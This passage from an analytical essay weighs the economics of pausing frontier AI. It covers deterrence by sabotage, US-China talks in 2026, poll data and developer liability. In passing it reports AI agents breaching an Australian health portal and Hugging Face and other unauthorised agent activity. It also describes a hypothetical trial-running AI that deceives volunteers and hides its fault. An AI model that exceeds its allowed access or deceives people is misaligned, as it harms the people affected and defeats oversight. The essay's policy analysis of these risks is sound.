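pL + M > C + qR

If the threat of sabotage halved q to 1% and M was $0.5 trillion, the threshold would fall from 0.83% to 0.33%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks on other countries' facilities. They argue that states already have the means and motive to threaten those facilities, and that governments could build a stable system of deterrence on that basis.

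*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but limited. Its main advantage over racing is that it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. The paper considers deterrence most important if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that an adversary is about to gain a decisive advantage. But it considers a permanent halt to progress through deterrence implausible, and it warns of military escalation. If developers made their systems very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

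The security work behind the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI could add to this instability, because better protection against theft and escapes also makes sabotage harder. A government can also threaten only the projects it knows about, so MAIM, like pacing between companies, depends on each side seeing what the other is doing.

### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

President Trump refused to slow AI down when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using his abbreviation for "super intelligence" (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). He called the technology "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed careful management. His argument was about growth and American leadership, which belong to C and R.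 His remarks don't show whether he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or would refuse a pause even if he thought it likely.

On the same day, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website. This was a clear change of tone from the first formal talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024. People who attended those talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. But Xi did not offer to slow development, and China can call for human control without giving anything up.

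The two governments have made some progress on narrower questions. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

After a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". By 11 November, Bessent still had no start date for the channel or details of how it would handle alerts (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop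 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). He said the governments also planned to exchange methods for evaluating models and testing them before release.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA the channel might cover cases where an AI agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

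Bessent also announced after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

None of these measures commits either country to a pause, so they do little to change q directly. They may help mainly by sharing information. If a Chinese model caused a serious incident and American officials heard about it promptly, both governments would have some of the same evidence about p, and each would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Exchanging testing methods could matter more in the long run, because a joint pause needs both sides to agree on which models are dangerous.

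### Countries that bear the risk without the industry

In the table above, countries without a large AI industry have the lowest threshold, at 0.07%. They would bear most of the harm from a global catastrophe but lose less from a pause, because they have fewer AI developers and investors and collect less tax from the industry. Some have already experienced the risk on a small scale. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

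Countries differ widely around this average. A country that makes AI chips or hosts data centres for foreign companies could lose a lot of income in a pause. A poor country with few doctors and no AI developer might still value better medical AI more than a rich one does, which would raise its C. Allies of the United States may also count part of R, because they rely on American power for their defence.

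The greater difficulty is that countries without frontier developers have little to pause, so banning frontier training within their borders would remove almost none of the danger. Their influence comes from their markets, their place in the supply chain and their diplomacy. The Netherlands, for example, has no developer on the scale of OpenAI but is home to the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

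The European Union's influence over AI developers comes mainly from controlling access to its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Commission could therefore keep a model out of Europe, but it could not stop an American company from training one in California. Control over sales comes too late if the danger arises during training or internal use, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

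Britain has moved closer to the American side of the rivalry. On 15 November, it and eight other partners joined the United States in signing a declaration about protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Australia, India, Japan and South Korea among the others. Such cooperation could help keep advanced chips from a rival, which would lower q. It could also make a later pause easier to enforce, although the signatories joined to secure the technology rather than to slow it.

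### When growth depends on AI

The example's $0.5 trillion pause cost is modest, and a government whose economy relies on AI investment might face a much larger one. Developers and cloud companies spend heavily on chips, buildings and power. If training stopped, much of that spending would stop too, along with the tax revenue and jobs it supports. Share prices would also fall, which would affect pensions and household spending. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth".

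One investor, on his blog Bayesian Investor, estimated how a pause would affect stock prices because he wanted to know what it would do to his own portfolio. He imagined an international agency enforcing drastic limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. His median estimate was that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. After a year the loss would be 17.6%, or $12.7 trillion. Companies developing frontier models would lose 69% of their value at first, and companies outside AI about 12%.

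This is one person's scenario, and he describes some of its assumptions as fairly arbitrary. He supposes that without a pause, investors would come to expect economic growth of 30% a year by 2040, far beyond anything in modern history. If they expected slower growth, they would lose less from a pause. Different assumptions about how much the economy depends on AI, and how much AI depends on new training, gave falls of between 19% and 36%.

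If a government nevertheless treated the $12.7 trillion as its pause cost, and rivalry stayed the same, its threshold would rise from 0.83% to 4.9%, almost as high as the developer's. That figure would overstate the national loss, because foreigners own some of the shares and a fall in share prices is different from a fall in national output. But officials who watch the stock market may well react to the larger number.

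The length of the pause made little difference in his model. Share prices immediately fell 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. If he is right, even a fairly short pause imposed by law would cause most of the fall, so concern about share prices would give a government little reason to choose a short one. The delays that companies chose in 2026 caused no comparable fall, presumably because investors expected them to end within weeks.

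A pause also becomes more expensive with each year that AI investment grows faster than the rest of the economy. A government that waits for clearer evidence can therefore expect its threshold for pausing to have risen by the time the evidence arrives.

### What officials answer for

Government officials can lose their jobs, so they may weigh a pause differently from the country they serve. Suppose that a model trained this year could cause a catastrophe, with an equal chance in each of the next ten years. An official who has two years left in office and ignores everything afterwards counts only a fifth of the loss, or $60 trillion, but the whole cost of the pause. Without rivalry, the official's threshold is $0.5 trillion divided by $60 trillion, or 0.83%, so a short time in office raises the threshold by as much as rivalry did.

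An official can be voted out only once, whether voters blame them for a recession or for a disaster that kills millions, much as a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a pause would raise an official's chance of losing office by ten percentage points, and a catastrophe would make the loss certain. An official who cared only about their career would then support a pause only if the chance of catastrophe without one was above 10%. Officials also have families and consciences, so few of them would decide on that basis alone.

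The harms of a pause are also easier to see than its benefits. Voters would notice falling share prices and a foreign company announcing the best model, and they would know who ordered the pause. If the pause prevented a catastrophe, nobody could prove it. By contrast, an official who approves a drug that harms people attracts more blame than one who delays a drug that would have saved lives, because the victims of delay don't know who they are. An agency that licensed AI models one at a time might therefore be too cautious, while a president who has to halt a whole industry is likely to act too late. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, wants an AI agency with powers like those of America's Food and Drug Administration (MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

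Visible incidents can reverse the incentive, since an official who ignored a warning would be to blame for the next disaster. The Trump administration's new interest in talks with China after Mythos fits this pattern, as does the forecast in National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* that comprehensive legislation may remain out of reach without a major AI incident. Officials would not feel this pressure if a danger became uncontrollable without warning.

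Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but a law imposing a pause would still face obstacles. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for "a pause on advanced AI development" on the new Congress's first day, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed her post. Other Democrats prefer safety standards, licences or liability. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump, who describes himself as "100% in favor" of the technology, remains in office until January 2029.

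Congress can demand information without his signature. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. Triolo's condition for a working channel with China was a domestic system for reporting incidents, so the committees could supply part of what the administration's agreement needs.

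## How do citizens weigh a pause, and do they agree with one another?

Citizens would suffer nearly all of the harm in a global catastrophe. As users, workers and patients, they would also bear most of the burden of delaying AI's benefits. But they would not share the harm or the burden equally, so their individual thresholds for a pause can differ by a factor of hundreds even when everyone agrees about the danger.

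### A healthy worker and a patient

Suppose a pause would cost a healthy worker $2,000, through slower pay rises and a smaller pension, and the worker values their life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. Their threshold is $2,000 divided by $10 million, or 0.02%, which is a fifth of society's 0.1% in the running example.

A patient with a disease that nobody can treat yet expects AI research to produce a cure in time, but a pause would bring a 5% chance that it comes too late. The patient could die from either the delay or a catastrophe, so the value of their life cancels and the threshold is a 5% chance of catastrophe. That is 250 times the worker's threshold and the same as the developer's. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the worker should want a pause and the patient should not.

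The patient's threshold is higher if the cure is less certain. If the patient has a 50% chance of surviving the disease without a pause and 45% with one, a catastrophe would take away only a 50% chance of survival, so the threshold is 5% divided by 50%, or 10%. A patient who had only a 5% chance of survival and would lose all of it in a pause should accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. These thresholds assume that patients count only their own lives. If the first patient cared about a child's life as much as their own, a catastrophe would cost two lives and the threshold would fall to 2.5%.

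Because of these differences, a majority can be wrong about what is best for the public as a whole. Suppose one person in a hundred is like the first patient, whose 5% risk of death is worth $500,000, and the rest are like the worker. A pause costs $6,980 per person on average, so it benefits the group as a whole only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.07%. The ninety-nine people like the worker would vote for a pause at any chance above 0.02%. At a 0.05% chance, each of them has an expected gain of $3,000 from a pause, or $297,000 in all, while the patient has an expected loss of $495,000. A government that followed the majority would therefore pause when the chance of catastrophe was still too low to justify it for the group.

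### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone but raises everyone's consumption by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

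The model needs a value for life. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption of $40,000. Society should use the AI for another year as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, so it should stop when

yearly risk > growth rate / value of a year of life

With growth at 10% and the value of a year of life at 6, the threshold is a risk of 1.67% a year. This is the cost–loss rule again, with growth as the cost of stopping and life as the loss. Jones tries two levels of risk, 1% and 2% a year, and says he made both up. At 2%, society should never switch the AI on.

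At 1% it should start, but not continue forever. As people become richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them and the threshold falls, reaching 1% when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. If income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

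| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, more money always makes life noticeably better, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is above 1, money can improve life only up to a limit, so a rich society would gain little from further growth and could lose a great deal.

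The same reasoning explains why people with different incomes might disagree. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and their threshold is 4% a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, the multiple is 13 and the threshold is about 0.8%. Jones concludes that people on low incomes would be more willing to gamble on AI, and that rich people or those very averse to risk would be less willing. This assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate.

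### Why longer lives change the answer

In the second model, society chooses between using AI permanently and never using it, and faces the risk of extinction only once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk society should accept. "Unlimited wealth" is an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and "longer lives" means AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

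| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points. Longer lives raise it by more than 20 points, because society would then be weighing lives against lives, as the patient does, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

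*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of doom at about 10–25% in interviews. With γ at 2 or 3, that risk is far too high to accept for income alone, but acceptable if AI doubles the human lifespan. Two people who agree on the risk could therefore disagree about AI if one expects it to cure ageing and the other expects only better products.

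Concern for future generations can also push in either direction. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because more would be lost in an extinction. If lives become longer, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. That extreme figure depends partly on assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones gets 50%.

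These thresholds are all for giving up AI forever, but a pause only postpones it. The same model, with γ at 2, can be used to compare adopting AI now with adopting it after a one-year pause that removes all the risk. The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.2%, compared with 4.9% for giving up AI permanently. If AI would also double life expectancy, the threshold for the pause rises to about 0.6%. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk and AI did not lengthen lives, the threshold would be about 1.6%. Someone could therefore consistently support a pause and oppose a ban, and most Americans seem to hold roughly that view.

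Jones points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so their thresholds would be lower than his.

### Why people who don't own AI companies might stop them

Growth in that model benefits everyone, but people who expect the gains to go to others have less reason to take risks for growth. Chen (2026) models this situation in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface himself and had AI agents generate nearly all of the rest.

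In the paper's example, a typical household receives 70% of all consumption and the owners of private AI companies receive the other 30%. Each year there is a 1% chance of a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger. Seven times out of ten, the household then receives all consumption, which more than doubles its own. Otherwise its share halves, and it consumes 25% less than before even though the economy is larger. The household can block AI development, but it then gives up 1% of its consumption every year.

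The household would gain from the leap on average, but it blocks development because it is extremely averse to losses (its γ is 10). By the usual formula, it would see the gamble as no better than a guaranteed 14% cut in consumption. Development is still efficient in the economist's sense that the winners could compensate the losers and remain better off, but nobody has promised the household compensation.

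The veto disappears if the household can buy shares in the private AI companies. It can then hold a stake that pays out when AI reduces its other income, and its consumption rises by 50% whichever way the leap turns out. The household objected only to a loss it could not insure against. Ordinary investors can already buy some AI shares, and Anthropic went public in November. But they can't buy the stakes that founders keep or shares in companies that don't exist yet, and people with few savings can buy few shares of any kind.

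The result has two weaknesses. Chen says in the preface that the proposition about the veto is wrong as written. He should have had the agents leave out the risk of extinction, and the proposition holds if they do. The result also depends on a very cautious household. With γ at 4, the value the paper uses to study share prices, the household would value the gamble the same as a certain gain of about 9% and would let development go ahead. The model shows how such a veto could arise, but it is weak evidence of how many people would want one.

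### Fear of losing income lowers the threshold

Someone who expects AI to take their job may benefit from a pause even if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the worker with the 0.02% threshold has a 4% chance of losing their job to AI, which would cost them $40,000, and a pause would prevent this. That protection is worth $1,600, so the pause costs the worker only $400 overall and the threshold falls to 0.004%. If the chance were 5%, the pause would cost nothing overall, and the worker should support it even if a catastrophe were impossible.

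This worker's threshold is too low from society's point of view. Part of the worker's lost income goes to an employer with lower costs or to customers who pay less, just as a rival gains the business that a pausing developer loses. Both the worker and the developer count a transfer as a loss, which can make the worker's threshold too low and the developer's too high. If a pause only postpones the job losses, the worker gains less from it and the threshold falls by less.

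In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs, with Generation Z, the youngest adults, the most pessimistic. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), concern about jobs is especially high among people who want the government to restrict AI, and people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

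This fits the argument, although it doesn't prove that fear for jobs causes support for restrictions. People who distrust AI in general might both expect it to take jobs and want to restrict it. Many people probably fear both losing work to AI and machines turning on people. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one of them, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. His main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the film *Terminator*.

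Better evidence that AI is safe might satisfy people who fear a catastrophe. It would do nothing for people who fear unemployment, but a share of AI companies' profits might satisfy them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Three polling organisations asked Americans about the pace of AI between February and September 2026, and a clear majority in each poll said it was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in May and 2% "too slow".

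The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Both the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses happened between the first of these polls and the last, but the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. Perhaps most people had not followed the news. Most people's thresholds may also be as low as the worker's, in which case they already wanted AI to slow down in February, and worse news could persuade only the few who did not.

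The polls are less consistent about who is most worried. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 percentage points. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, the gap was only five points (71% and 66%). Opinion may have become more partisan over the summer, or the pollsters' methods may explain the difference. The polls also differ on age. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to tell YouGov that the pace was about right.

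Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed. The question wasn't about a pause, so we can infer little from it about how people elsewhere would see one.

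Trust in governments also varies between countries. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. People who expect a government to enforce a pause badly should expect it to remove less of the danger, which raises their threshold for supporting one. Distrust of companies makes a pause more attractive, because it raises people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Many Americans distrust both. The Next Web reports that 67% do not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% do not trust companies to manage it responsibly.

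### When the question mentions a cost or a rival

The question "Is AI developing too fast?" gives people no reason to prefer speed, but other pollsters have asked them to choose between caution and some benefit of going faster. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes the Axios Harris poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten wanted careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

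The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, has sponsored similar polls. In July 2023, 72% of its 1,001 respondents wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. A year later, it polled 1,040 people and included questions about China. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

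| Poll | Argument for speed in the question | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023, in Axios | None | 72% | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | None | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | None | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | None | 64% | 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | Faster progress | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Staying ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
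| AIPI, June 2024, in TIME | Advantage over China | 50% | 23% |

Roughly 20% of people choose speed when the question includes a reason to go faster, compared with 2–8% when it doesn't. But mentioning China may not explain the difference. The Pew and AP-NORC polls let people say the pace was about right, and 19% and 27% did, respectively. The Axios Harris and Fox News polls offered only two choices, so some people with that view probably picked speed. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one.

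The choices were also unbalanced. "Careful" sounds better than "rapid", and a careful approach need not be slow. Another AIPI question in 2024 described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about China could have chosen either caution or being first. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% chose caution.

Americans are also divided on how much the race matters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. The share who thought it extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30, and 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. In the government's formula, this is a disagreement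 about R, the loss from falling behind. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, but respondents could rate both as highly important and didn't have to choose between them.

The polls that AIPI paid for are not obviously more favourable to caution than independent ones. In AIPI's 2023 poll, 72% favoured slowing down, close to the 71% who answered "too fast" in YouGov's 2026 poll. When both Fox News and AIPI mentioned China in their questions, Fox News, which does not campaign for a slowdown, found a larger majority for caution. The wording of the answer choices seems to affect the results more than who paid for the poll.

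The polls differ in method, though. According to *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI found the 1,007 likely voters for its June 2026 poll through web panels and weighted their answers partly by whether they passed attention checks. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that used text messages and an online panel. AP-NORC selects its panel members by probability sampling, which gives a better basis for generalising to the whole population. Campaign groups also choose their own questions and have less reason to publish answers that don't help their cause.

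### From a poll answer to a threshold

People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may mean that they want better rules, or that they are tired of seeing AI in every product, so it is risky to conclude that their estimate of the danger is above their threshold. Some may also expect to lose nothing from a pause. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), only 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expect a negative one. For a person in the second group, a pause might be a gain in itself, in which case the cost–loss ratio is zero or below and the probability of catastrophe is irrelevant.

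Even when a person supports a pause because of the risk, we learn only that their threshold is lower than their estimate. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, their threshold could be 4% or 0.004%. The higher the estimate, the less we learn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60%. If they put the risk at 50%, the worker, the patient with a 5% threshold and the developer in the example should all want to stop. Among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%, so a researcher's support for a pause would tell us a little more about their threshold.

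These questions measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. Few surveys measure how likely it would have to be before they would give something up to prevent it. Without that threshold, a poll can't distinguish people who see a large danger from people who would lose little by pausing.

The September CBS News poll comes somewhat closer because it distinguished slowing AI from stopping it. Most of the 2,051 adults were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. They thought the United States needed AI to compete, and many hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. This is consistent with Jones's model, in which the risk threshold is 0.2% for a one-year pause and 4.9% for giving up AI, so a person who put the risk at 1% would choose the pause but not give up AI. However, people who simply prefer a moderate answer to an extreme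 one would also respond this way.

Poll respondents also give up nothing by supporting a pause. The survey of chatbot users described earlier was a better test because it offered people specific, though hypothetical, sums of money. Half of the users would have given up chatbots for a year for about $132, while the average was about $1,488. If we treat those sums as the cost of a pause and value a life at $10 million, the thresholds are about 0.001% and 0.015%. The cost to users could be lower because a pause would leave existing chatbots available, but these figures leave out wages, pensions and medical research. Still, they suggest that many people could have a threshold even lower than the worker's.

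People can use chatbots and tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without being hypocritical. One person who stops using them does almost nothing to reduce the danger, just as a small developer does little by pausing alone, but that person might gladly accept a pause that applied to everyone.

A survey could measure thresholds more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different combinations of risk and cost. One group might consider a year's pause that cost each household $500 and prevented a 1% chance of catastrophe, while another considered one that cost $5,000 and prevented a 0.1% chance. The typical threshold would lie roughly where support fell to half, and comparing patients, parents and people worried about their jobs would show how much it varied. The answers would still be hypothetical, and many people find it hard to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, the range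 in which many of their thresholds may lie.

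## What would make developers bear more of the loss?

The developer in the running example continues until the chance of catastrophe reaches 5%, while society should stop at 0.1%. A government could narrow this gap by making the developer pay, through fines, lawsuits, insurance premiums or taxes. The timing of the payment matters as much as its size. A penalty after a catastrophe raises the developer's loss, L, but by no more than the developer owns. A charge for failing to pause is due whether or not a catastrophe follows, so it lowers the net cost of pausing.

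### The same fine, before and after

Suppose the developer has revenue of $65 billion a year and faces a fine, F, of $2 billion, about 3% of that. If the fine is due only after a catastrophe, the developer should pause when

p > C/(L + F)

If it is due whenever the developer carries on, the developer should pause when

p > (C − F)/L

| Fine | Threshold if due only after a catastrophe | Threshold if due for carrying on |
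|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| $2 billion | 4.99% | 4.8% |
| $49 billion | 4.77% | 0.1% |

A $2 billion charge for carrying on lowers the threshold twenty times as far as a $2 billion fine after a catastrophe, because a developer facing a 5% chance of catastrophe expects to pay the fine only one time in twenty. The middle column also overstates the fine's effect. The catastrophe in the example already takes the developer's whole $1 trillion, so the developer would have nothing left to pay a fine with, and its threshold would stay at 5%.

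For the company's threshold to match society's, the charge for carrying on has to be $49 billion, nearly the whole cost of the pause. Smaller charges have more effect on short pauses. On the earlier estimate, a six-week delay that loses no customers costs a company of this size about $12 billion, so its threshold is 1.2%. A $2 billion charge lowers that to 1%.

A charge of this kind is difficult to apply because someone has to decide when a pause is due. If every new model incurred the charge, developers would pay it even for models that posed almost no risk, and might build fewer of them. If only dangerous models incurred it, an official or a test would have to identify them, which brings back the dispute over p. In Tan's race model, the charge for carrying on is a deposit that a player forfeits by deploying without certification, which leaves this judgment to the certifier.

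### Suing for harm that has happened

Tort law in most countries already penalizes harm after it happens, by letting people sue whoever injured them or damaged their property. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the current rules are too weak for advanced AI.

Under negligence, the usual rule in the United States, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Courts interpret this narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the journey was worth the risk to other people. Weil thinks a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability if a criminal bypassed its safeguards and used the model for a huge fraud, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating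 AI Risk* (2024), his summary of a longer law review article, adds that courts do not count leaving a system unbuilt or unreleased as a reasonable precaution. Negligence law can therefore penalise a developer for skipping a test but not for failing to pause.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants courts or state legislatures to extend it to training and deploying advanced systems whose behaviour developers can't predict or control. A developer would then pay for any harm these systems caused, as far as it could afford to, so it would have a reason to delay a model when the best available precautions were not good enough.

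Anthropic proposed a weaker rule in a letter to California lawmakers about a 2024 bill. It accepted that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster. Weil objects that best practice may not protect anyone while the safety of advanced AI is unsolved, and that nobody could sue after human extinction.

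He also argues that strict liability would not slow useful AI, because developers and their customers would be willing to pay for the harm unless it nearly equaled the benefits. This is true only if a developer can charge customers for most of the benefits. Since innovators seem to keep only a few percent of the benefits, strict liability could make a developer too cautious about accidents that it can pay for in full.

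### Damages for a disaster that nearly happened

Strict liability does not help with harms too large for any company to pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts can add to the victim's compensation. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much larger, the developer would also pay for the risk of the larger harm.

His example is a system that runs a drug trial, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. Their injuries are limited, but neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might hide the fault until it could do far more damage. Punitive damages would charge the developer for that risk while the developer still exists and can pay.

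Whether this works depends on how many such warning shots occur for each catastrophe. Weil says that with 1,000, courts can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as anyone could insure, but with only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks. In the running example, the developer's threshold matches society's when its total expected loss per catastrophe is $50 trillion. It already stands to lose $1 trillion of its own, so punitive damages from the warning shots have to supply the other $49 trillion.

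| Warning shots per catastrophe | Damages needed for each | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $49 billion | 0.1% |
| 100 | $490 billion | 0.1% |
| 10 | $4.9 trillion, but it can pay only $1 trillion | 0.45% |
| 1 | $49 trillion, but it can pay only $1 trillion | 2.5% |
| None | None | 5% |

Even ten warning shots would remove most of the gap if courts took everything the developer owned after one minor incident. No court is likely to do that, and $49 billion would be an extraordinary award too. American courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no case that based the sum on harm that did not occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a warning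 shot did $10 million of damage, that guideline would suggest a limit of about $90 million.

The table assumes that the warning shots and the catastrophe have the same causes, so that a pause prevents both. If their causes differ, a developer could avoid the damages by eliminating the small incidents while the risk of catastrophe remained. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to a reader of his summary and says the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

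The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case he has in mind, and OpenAI has reported enough other unauthorised activity by its agents to suggest that such warning shots are common. They might be a fair guide to the risk of losing control of a system, but they are a much poorer guide to the risk that a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, because the first successful attempt might be the catastrophe.

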